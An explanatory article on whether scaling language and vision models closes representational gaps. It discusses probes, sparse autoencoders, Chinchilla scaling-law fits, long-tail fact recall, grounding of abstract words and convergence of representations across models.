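# Does scaling AI models close their representational gaps? The limits set by missing interventions, missing sensors and changing conditions

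## What is a representational gap, and what does it mean to scale a model?

A representational gap is a distinction that matters for a task but that a machine-learning model does not represent, or represents but does not use. For example, a model that reads patients' records has a gap if it gives the same output for two diseases that need different treatments. Much of the progress in AI since about 2020 has come from scaling, which means increasing a model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the amount of data it learns from and the computation used to train it. Larger models make fewer prediction errors, but whether scaling can close a gap depends on why the gap exists. Sometimes the training data held too few examples. In other cases, nobody ran the experiment that would have revealed the distinction, no instrument recorded the relevant quantity, or the world changed after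 training.

### Models, representations and concepts

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs examples through the function and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve the predictions. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). To get from input to output, it computes long lists of numbers, and the list for a given input is the model's representation of that input. A concept is a distinction that sorts inputs, such as "has pneumonia" for patients or "past tense" for verbs.

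Philosophers have long tied representation to information. Smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature (*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024), and a model's internal state may similarly carry information about whether a patient has pneumonia. Carrying information is a weak requirement, and the philosopher Harding adds that the system must use the information to perform the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defends closely related conditions but drops Harding's third, that a state must be capable of misrepresenting. That condition is still useful, because a model that wrongly flags pneumonia in a healthy patient has misapplied a distinction it represents, which is a different failure from lacking the distinction.

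People use the word "gap" for three situations that call for different remedies. First, the model may lack the concept, so its internal states are the same whether or not the concept applies. Second, the concept may be present but unused, so the internal states differ but the difference has no effect on the output. Third, the model may organise the concept differently from humans. For instance, a hospital model might represent what doctors call heart failure through several internal patterns that follow the order of tests and prescriptions, with no single pattern for the disease. This third situation is a representational gap only if the unfamiliar arrangement loses a distinction the task requires, because a model can group patients in an unusual way and still predict well.

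### How researchers test for a concept

The simplest test is behavioural. A researcher gives the model two inputs that differ only in the concept being tested and checks whether the outputs differ as they should. Passing such tests across many varied cases is good evidence that the model represents and uses the concept. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the concept or may represent it without using it.

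To tell them apart, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal states. *Conditional probing* (2021) formalizes the procedure. Let X be the input, φ(X) the model's representation of it and Y the property, such as the part of speech of a word. The researcher uses one set of examples to fit a function that maps φ(X) to a probability for each value of Y, and another set to score it. A standard case is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers probe it for the state of the board.

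A successful probe can be weaker evidence than it seems. Processing an input cannot add information about it, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) derives from this, under a mild assumption, that the internal states of a language model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. A powerful enough probe could therefore succeed by computing the property itself. A weak probe avoids that problem but may miss information that is there, and *DirectProbe* (2021) points out that the result depends on the choice of classifier and even on how it is initialised and trained. Conditional probing offers a partial remedy by counting only what the representation adds beyond a baseline. To find out whether the model *uses* the concept, researchers have to alter the internal state and see whether the output changes.

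Probes also require someone to name the concept first, which sparse autoencoders don't. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each internal state as a combination of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. They then look at which inputs activate a given pattern and, if those inputs share a theme, label the pattern. This can turn up categories that no doctor would have listed. But if no pattern for a disease appears, the model may still represent the disease, because the autoencoder may have failed to isolate it.

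### Four causes, in one hospital

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes several models trained on medical records, among them BEHRT, trained on the histories of 1.6 million patients, MOTOR, trained on 55 million records, and ETHOS, which predicts the next events in a patient's timeline. A hypothetical model of this kind at one large hospital would take in everything in a patient's record so far and predict what the record will show next. Its gaps could have four causes.

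A representational gap may come from poor coverage. Suppose a rare disease appears in three records out of a million. The signs that distinguish it are in the data, but either three cases are too few to learn them from or the model is too small to represent them. More records of the same kind would contain more cases.

A gap can also come from a missing intervention, meaning that nobody set a variable from outside and observed the result. Doctors at this hospital give a certain drug mainly to their sickest patients, so the records show that patients on the drug die more often than others. A model can predict those deaths very accurately and still have no basis for predicting what the drug would do for a patient who would not normally receive it.

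Another kind of gap comes from a missing sensor. For example, two diseases might look the same in every entry of a hospital's records because the hospital never runs the one laboratory test that could tell them apart. "Sensor" here means any channel through which a variable gets into the data, including a doctor's written note.

Finally, the regime may change, as when a new virus arrives the year after training ended and the old link between symptoms and outcomes no longer holds. The virus resembles the rare disease in that the training data contain few or no cases of either, but a larger sample from the same years would include more cases of the rare disease and still none of the virus.

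### The scaling law

Scaling a model here means increasing its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute used for training, while keeping the kind of data fixed. In practice, developers rarely keep it fixed. They also select better data, train further with rewards and allow more computation per answer, and improvements from these changes are not evidence about scale alone.

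The best-known formula for the effect of scale comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the equation

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the results.

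The three terms split the error into parts. E is the irreducible loss, the loss of an ideal predictor with the same inputs as the model. The parameter term, A/N^a, is the extra loss of the best possible model with only N parameters. The data term, B/D^b, is the further loss from training that model on a finite sample in a single pass. As N and D grow without limit, the parameter and data terms approach zero, so L approaches E.

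The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a figure and refitted the equation, which gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They found that rounding had distorted the published exponents and that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the 2022 team confirmed.

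The 2022 team used their analysis to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows its predicted loss using the unrounded 2022 constants and using the re-estimated ones. The last row multiplies both parameters and tokens by ten, which takes about a hundred times the compute.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 fit | Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 fit |
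|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| Parameter term | 0.0852 | 0.0815 |
| Data term | 0.1423 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9209 | 1.9739 |
| Predicted loss, ten times N and D | 1.8062 | 1.8862 |

On either fit, a hundredfold increase in compute removes roughly half of the reducible loss and leaves E unchanged. The gains are slow because the exponents are small. Under the 2022 values, halving the parameter term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about eleven times as much text.

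The table also shows that estimates of E are uncertain. The 2022 fit predicts a loss of 1.8062 for the larger model, which is below 1.8172, the lowest loss any model can reach under the 2024 fit. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, shifted every model's parameter count by a fixed amount, up to about 40 million in either direction, and the fitted E moved between 1.565 and 1.897. They judge the practical advice of about twenty tokens per parameter to be robust overall, but extrapolation is less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that match the data at least as well as the standard fit. The compute these curves imply for reaching the same target loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with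 a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the 2022 formula predicts worse the further the test runs lie beyond the fitted ones. The general shape of the law is much better supported than any particular value of E.

### Irreducible relative to which inputs?

Hoffmann and colleagues define E, which they call the "entropy of natural text", in terms of the best prediction of the next token *given the previous tokens*, up to a maximum length. E therefore depends on the information the model receives and is not a fixed property of language.

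Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They find that the lowest achievable loss given n previous tokens, H_n, approaches a limit, and that the remaining distance shrinks roughly as n^−γ. They estimate γ at 0.325 for a collection of simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. At those rates, ten times more context removes about half of the remaining distance, though they fitted the exponents on fairly short contexts.

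Their theory also explains how more data helps. A model can use a correlation between distant words only if the correlation stands out from sampling noise, which is of order 1/√P for P training tokens. Detecting a correlation one tenth as strong therefore takes a hundred times as much text. More data lets a model use fainter patterns, but only if the inputs contain them.

It is uncertain how high the floor is for current models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte for models that see 512 bytes of context, compared with 0.638 for the best model measured, Kimi-K2-Base. If that is right, more scale could remove only about 7% of that model's loss at that context length. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) favours a rival formula whose floor can be close to zero, on the grounds that a long enough passage occurs only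 once in any finite collection of text, so its continuation in that collection is certain. This holds for the collection but gives little reason to expect certainty about new text, and the paper accepts that an idealised, infinite source of text may have a floor above zero.

E also combines different kinds of ignorance. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the floor as H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the output Y that remains when the input X is known, and divides it into two parts. One part is resolvable, because the missing information exists and someone could supply it. The other is subjective, as when readers disagree about which ending of a story is best. Majumdar puts medical diagnosis among the tasks where the whole floor is resolvable, since more tests can help. This assumes that tests could always remove all the uncertainty, but some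 outcomes may be matters of chance. The division still explains why a loss curve cannot identify a missing sensor. A test that nobody ran and a coin toss raise E in the same way, although only adding the test to the inputs would lower it.

### The question

A falling loss does not show which distinctions a model has gained. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law with compute, from a strong one, that new abilities emerge as loss falls. It argues that the weak version makes testable predictions, while the strong version does not specify which abilities will appear or when. The loss is also an average, so it can hide a large improvement on rare cases. Suppose one token in a million in the hospital's records concerns the rare disease, and a larger model raises the probability of the correct token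 there from 1% to 90%. The average loss drops by about 0.0000045, which is far too little to see in any of the fits above, even though it may be the only improvement that matters for those patients.

In this formula, poor coverage falls under the parameter and data terms, which shrink with scale, and a missing sensor raises E. The formula has no term for missing interventions or changing conditions. L measures how well a model predicts records produced by doctors' ordinary decisions, so even a model that reached E might be wrong about a treatment decided in some other way. Every term is also an average over the source of the training data, which the new virus has altered. But these are only the implications of one equation. A model might still learn something about interventions or new conditions indirectly, for instance from written reports of experiments, so the equation doesn't settle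 which of the four causes scale acts on in practice.

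## Do larger models lack fewer concepts?

Larger models answer more questions about rare facts, and the improvement is regular enough that one researcher uses it to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose them. But each further gain takes about ten times as many parameters. Other gaps shrink much less or show no consistent trend with size, especially where a model already represents a distinction but does not use it.

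### Rare facts

Models learn common facts more reliably than rare ones. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this by counting the training documents relevant to each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They tested several families of models, including BLOOM, which ranges from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were ten thousand.

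Rare questions might be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues ran two checks. People given the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many documents, which suggests that the documents themselves affect accuracy.

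On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy also rose linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take over 10^18 parameters, more than five million times as many as the largest BLOOM has. The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times lower, so the estimate is very rough. Kandpal and colleagues expected little from adding more data of the usual kind, because different web collections tend to cover the same facts. The counts of relevant documents in different collections had correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

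Models that work with images show a similar pattern. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in five datasets of captioned images, and tested 34 models on those concepts without further training. Accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in its frequency. Steady improvement on a concept therefore takes exponentially more examples of it.

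The most extensive recent test is Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Li wrote 1,400 questions that a model can hardly answer by reasoning, such as the year in which an obscure museum opened, and sorted them into seven tiers of difficulty. For instance, a question belongs to the fourth tier if a model with 235 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 32 billion does not. Some of the hardest questions ask for the field and one work of a computer scientist with only 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the average score rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters (R² = 0.910).

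The average hides large differences between tiers:

| Tier, from common to obscure | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 2.2 |

Small models already answer most first-tier questions correctly, so size adds little there, and even the largest open models fail most questions in the last tier. Within each tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. The seven curves start to rise at different model sizes, so their average looks like a straight line. The slope of 15.9 therefore depends partly on how Li spread the questions over the tiers.

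Li's method also favours a trend with size. He used six models of increasing capability to assign the tiers, and dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one missed. Such questions are often ambiguous, which is a reason to drop them, but doing so also removes some of the cases where size did not help. Larger models have usually been trained on more text as well, so the slope is not the effect of parameter count alone.

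A second result in the same work still suggests that parameters matter. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to see whether newer models of a given size know more. At a fixed size, scores rose by about 0.13 points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. By contrast, a proposed rule called the Densing Law holds that the size needed for a given level of ability on reasoning tests halves every three and a half months. If that applied to rare facts, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.29 points a month. The data rule out a gain that fast, although they allow up to about a third of a point a month. Better training methods seem to have made small models much better at reasoning while adding few rare facts.

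### How much fits into a parameter?

A model may lack a rare fact because it doesn't have the capacity to store it or because the fact appeared too few times in its training data. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

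In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models, from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured capacity on random data, which contain no patterns, so a model can reduce its error only by memorising. The models memorised until they reached capacity. When trained on more text than they could hold, the models memorised less of each example and began to generalise.

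Both figures imply that storage grows in proportion to parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They trained very small single-layer language models on made-up facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the narrowest model that could memorise all of them. A model's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For between 45 and 49,920 facts, the required width grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, so the number a model could hold grew exponentially with its width. They attribute the earlier, less favourable estimates to short training and limited tuning. Their own models saw each fact up to 40,000 times.

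The result is less dramatic once all the parameters are counted. A model also has an embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for every entity and relation, and in these experiments the table grew with the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues report the table separately, so their favourable figure covers only the rest of the network. The table must matter, because the total number of parameters has to grow at least in proportion to the number of random facts. Each random fact takes a certain number of bits to specify, and a parameter stored with fixed precision can hold only a limited number. Structured facts need fewer parameters. When the researchers added symmetric relations, or relations that follow from two others, the models used the regularities to store more facts.

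Repetition also affects how much a model stores. According to Basareh and colleagues, the 2-bit figure in *Physics of Language Models* holds when a model sees each fact 1,000 times, and drops to 1 bit at 100 times. Facts that appear in only a handful of documents are repeated far less than that. Limited capacity is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of what the largest models lack. Size could still matter, because a larger model may learn more each time it sees a fact. Li cites experiments in which models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts more effectively than models with 1 billion. In the hospital example, a larger model might learn more about the rare disease, but still from only three records.

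### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate storage from recall. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the answer and asked it either to continue the passage or to answer a question about what comes next. They counted the fact as stored if the model succeeded more than half the time on either task. For the fact to count as known, the model also had to answer four questions correctly without the passage. Two were in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two were in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

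Increasing model size mainly increased how many facts the models stored. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without writing out intermediate steps. With these steps, models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The leading models were only a few percentage points less likely to store obscure facts than popular ones, but the difference in recall often exceeded 25 points.

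Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success out of two but counts as known only after four out of four. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each of the four questions would fail at least one of them for about a quarter of the facts. Calderon and colleagues have better evidence from reverse questions. Models did worse on these than on forward questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could pick it from a list, so they had probably stored the information.

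These findings fit with Li's if the two tests cover different facts. Developers are likely to prioritise Wikipedia, and a leading model may well have stored nearly all of it. Li's hardest questions cover much more obscure facts, and the best models answer only about 22–28% of them, partly by guessing. Li also found that written reasoning helped most on questions of medium difficulty and did not help on the hardest ones. One would expect this if models have trouble retrieving moderately rare facts and never stored most of the very rare ones.

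Sparse autoencoders can also miss a concept that a model has, especially a rare one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million patterns on the same language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The rarer a concept was, the larger an autoencoder had to be to contain a pattern for it. Even the largest had patterns for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

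### What comes to mind when a model hears "justice"?

The difference between having a concept and using it is clearest in a study of abstract words. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated three psychology experiments on 21 language models. In two of them, participants listed whatever came to mind for a word, such as a courtroom, anger or fairness for "justice". In the third, participants rated words on given scales.

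The first listing experiment used 293 abstract nouns. Each model listed four properties per noun, ten times. Another language model then sorted the properties into four categories: sensory and motor experience, internal states and emotions, social content, and associations with other words. The researchers calculated the share of each noun's properties in each category, correlated the models' shares with people's across all the nouns, and averaged the correlations over the four categories. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an average correlation of 0.375 with people, whereas two separate groups of people would reach about 0.97 with each other.

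The models listed more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. They also resembled each other much more than they resembled people. In the second listing experiment, which used 236 other abstract words, five properties per word and different categories, the best model's agreement was 0.361, against a human ceiling of 0.91. Agreement was somewhat better for concrete words, at 0.29 to 0.53.

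In the rating experiment, models judged 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality, by scoring statements like "I relate this word to emotion" from 1 to 7. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.760 with human ratings. The human ceiling is about 0.89 in the main text but 0.78 in the appendix that explains the calculation, so it is unclear whether the model is still clearly below people or has nearly caught up.

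The contrast indicates that the model has the relevant information but makes little use of it when the instruction leaves open what to list. When a question names the dimension, the model rates how strongly "justice" relates to emotion much as people do, which it could not do without some representation of that relation. Chlapanis and colleagues found further support inside two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, where sparse autoencoders contained patterns that tracked many of the human ratings with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. When they artificially strengthened the pattern for social content in the 4B model, the share of social properties in its lists rose by 14.7%. They treat this as a check that they had labelled the pattern correctly, since strengthening it doesn't make the lists human-like overall.

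Size had very different effects on the two tasks. The table compares models from the same family, which is more reliable than comparing all 21, because the sizes of the closed models are only estimates.

| Model | Listing, first experiment | Rating, all dimensions | Rating, sensory | Rating, motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.270 | 0.297 | −0.086 | 0.491 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.292 | 0.559 | 0.326 | 0.693 |
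| Gemma 3 27B | 0.196 | 0.706 | 0.704 | 0.614 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.283 | 0.341 | −0.161 | 0.528 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.707 | 0.729 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.314 | 0.507 | 0.321 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.373 | 0.703 | 0.807 | 0.375 |

Ratings improved with size in all three families, mostly on the sensory dimensions. Motor ratings, which concern movement, did not improve consistently. In the listing task, the larger Llama and Qwen models did somewhat better, but the largest Gemma did worst of all 21 models. GPT-OSS's score also fell, from 0.302 at 20 billion parameters to 0.199 at 120 billion. Overall, listing scores showed no trend with size that would bring models near the human level.

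Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that more scale and more text will probably not close the gap. Their experiments support this for the models tested, but not necessarily for other kinds of training, since nobody trained these models to list properties as people do. The difference also may not be a defect, because a model that lists "law" before "anger" may still reason well about justice. It is a representational gap only for tasks that depend on what people spontaneously associate with a word, such as predicting how an audience will react to a speech.

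### Words and pictures

A model can also represent a concept when it reads the word but fail to use it when it sees a picture. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of the words in multiple-choice exam questions with generated images, so a picture of playing cards might replace the word "cards". The test has 1,516 questions with about 4.6 images each. All 42 models did worse on the version with images, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points and 19.6 on average.

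The researchers tested whether accuracy fell simply because the images made the input longer. When they restored the original words and added blank white images, accuracy changed by no more than one point. They also replaced words with pictures of the same words in print. For seven of the nine models tested this way, most of the loss came from difficulty recognising natural pictures, and little from processing an image as such. The pictures themselves may explain some of the loss, since two human annotators failed to identify roughly one in ten.

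Training compute had a small effect. Among older open models with published compute figures, a tenfold increase went with a gap that was 2.8 percentage points smaller (the paper writes 2.8%, but it defines the gap as one accuracy minus another). At that rate, it would take about nine tenfold increases to remove the average gap of 25.5 points among models that do not write out their reasoning. The relationship is weak (R² = 0.253), and this extrapolation should not be taken literally.

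The absolute gap is also a poor measure for weak models, because a model that gets few questions right can lose only a few. InternVL2-1B dropped from 45% to 18%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The larger InternVL2-8B dropped from 77% to 29%, a much bigger fall in points but almost the same proportion of its original score. When Hua and colleagues divided the gap by the accuracy on text, the trend with compute became much more regular (R² = 0.811), and the relative gap shrank by 7.9% per tenfold increase in compute. Scale appears to help more steadily than the headline figure suggests, but still slowly.

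Changes in training affected the gap more than a tenfold increase in compute did. Models that write out their reasoning had an average gap of 10.1 points. Many of these are also newer and stronger, but the difference remains between two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, with a gap of 18.4 points for the ordinary version and 10.9 for the reasoning version. Instructing ordinary models to reason step by step did not reliably help. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 116,722 examples in which images replaced some of the words, which reduced its gap from 23.2 points to 16.7. Training it on the same examples in plain text instead widened the gap to 26.8 points.

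### Correct outputs without the underlying structure

A model could also give the right outputs and still represent the problem badly. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call this a "fractured entangled representation" in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. "Fractured" means that the network stores one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, as several unconnected pieces. "Entangled" means that it mixes things that should be independent, so changing one also alters the other.

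Kumar and colleagues compared two sets of small networks that each draw a single picture. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors selected pictures they liked and the software produced variations of them. The researchers trained the other set in the standard way to draw the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical. But when they varied a single parameter in the Picbreeder network for a skull, the mouth opened or an eye closed, whereas similar changes in the trained network mostly distorted the image. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, which could harm generalisation and further learning.

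This proves that identical outputs can come from very different representations, but it is weak evidence about large models. A network that has to draw only one skull gains nothing from representing the mouth separately, while a language model is trained on the same concept in millions of contexts and can save capacity by reusing one representation of it. The Picbreeder networks also had an unusual history, because people selected them step by step for being interesting. Kumar and colleagues did not measure how fracture changes with size in language models. If the representations of separately trained models become more alike as the models grow, that would be evidence against each model ending up with its own arbitrary set of fractured representations, though they could all share the same flaws.

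Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a case where the correct structure is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the movements of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. Newton's law gives the force behind these movements as

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further on a small amount of data about forces, on the reasoning that a model which had already captured Newton's law should pick up this task easily and apply it to new cases. It didn't. When they searched for a formula that would summarise the model's force predictions, they obtained one that bore no resemblance to Newton's law, and a different one for each sample of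 solar systems.

Similarly, they found that Othello models tended to treat two positions alike if both allowed the same next moves, even when the boards differed. Predicting legal moves only requires telling positions apart by the moves they allow. So even if a probe can recover the whole board from Othello-GPT, the model may not rely on the board when it learns a new task.

One reply is that the model did not need to represent the force. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model can likewise predict a planet's position by fitting the right ellipse. On this view, the model has a gap only for tasks that involve forces. Another reply is that the test measures how readily a model applies what it has learned to a new task. A model could represent masses and distances and still fail, just as the models in *The Grounding Gap* represented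 emotional content that they did not list.

Both replies leave a problem for scaling. The prediction error on these orbits was already very small, so a larger model trained on them would reduce it only slightly by replacing ellipses with Newton's law. The improvement would be greater if the data included cases where the ellipses fail, such as one planet passing close to another.

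## Are larger models converging on the same picture of the world?

Separately trained models arrange inputs in similar ways, and by some measures they become more alike as they improve. There is good evidence that image and language models sort the world into similar broad categories, but much weaker evidence that they agree on finer distinctions. Even complete agreement would not prove that the models have no gaps, because they could all lack the same distinction.

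### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that real objects cast on a wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and a model that predicts either well enough will represent the world that produced them.

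Huh and colleagues expect scale to drive this convergence. Fewer representations work well for a hundred tasks than for ten, so training on more varied data leaves less room for models to differ. If there is a best representation, larger models are also more likely to come close to it, because they can compute a wider range of functions. Finally, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and they suggest that this tendency grows with size, which would make large models less likely to use their extra capacity to fit the same data in different, complicated ways.

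They also proved that convergence happens in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of separate events, and each sensor produces exactly one distinct record for each event. A model learns to distinguish pairs of records that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best such model gives two records a and b a similarity equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

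PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a)·P(b) is what it would be if they were independent. For example, if lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of time windows and occur together in 0.5%, the ratio of the first to the second is 0.005/0.0001 = 50, so the model places them close together. Since every event has exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions. An image model and a language model would then learn the same table of similarities, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

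Real data give the argument some support. Huh and colleagues calculated how similar colours are from how often they occur near each other in images, and compared the results with colour similarities in language models. Both sets of similarities roughly matched human colour perception.

The proof depends on the one-to-one records, and Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real inputs are not like this. A description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of the experience of watching one, and it is hard to draw a picture that means "I believe in the freedom of speech". They accepted that models cannot reach the same representation from fundamentally different information. They suggested that similarity rises only to a cap set by the information the inputs share and by each model's capacity, but they did not know whether this cap would matter in practice. They also noted that models built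 for one narrow task might not converge, and that some of the similarity could come from researchers' preference for systems that resemble humans.

### Counting shared neighbours

To measure similarity, Huh and colleagues used mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. Suppose one model reads chest X-rays and another reads the doctors' written reports on the same n patients. For each patient, a researcher finds the k other patients whose X-rays have the most similar representations in the image model. The researcher then does the same with the reports in the language model and counts how many patients are on both lists:

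overlap = average over patients i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists of neighbours for patient i. The score is 1 if the lists are always identical and 0 if they never share a patient.

Unrelated models would still share a few neighbours by chance. The second list contains k of the n − 1 other patients, so each patient on the first list has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being on the second. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the values Huh and colleagues used, that chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. Two unrelated models would therefore share, on average, roughly one neighbour for every ten patients.

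Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 image models, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to each other. They also compared image models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the image models. The shared fraction reached 0.16, about sixteen times the chance level, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differed. They left open whether the remaining difference is noise or a real disagreement.

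### Scores that rise with model size

Neighbour overlap ignores how far apart the neighbours are, but other measures compare the whole arrangement of items. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), tabulates the similarity between every pair of items in each model and measures how closely the two tables match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common.

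One reason is width, the length d of the list of numbers that represents each item. Long random lists are almost all equally dissimilar, so any two tables made from them look alike. Gröger and colleagues calculated that the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, a ratio that reached 8 in the comparison of image and language models. The chance level of neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

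Depth also raises the scores. Every layer of a model has its own representation, and researchers usually compare all pairs of layers and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs. The highest of 768 scores will be well above the average by luck alone, and deeper models have more pairs to compare.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs. They assigned the captions to the images at random, which destroys any real correspondence, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they took the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded. If s is the original score and 1 is the maximum, the calibrated score is

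(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while neighbour overlap kept a correlation of about 0.85. The models did not agree on the distances between neighbouring items. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement.

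### From a thousand images to 15 million

A nearest neighbour among 1,024 images may not be very similar to the original. A model might match a photograph of a car with any other vehicle because the collection contains nothing closer. In a much larger collection, an image model and a language model might find different but sensible matches. The image model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption that mentions the same make of car.

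Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this with the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. They kept the same 1,024 captioned images as starting points and searched for their nearest neighbours in increasingly large collections. With k = 10, the overlap between the two models' neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million images. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

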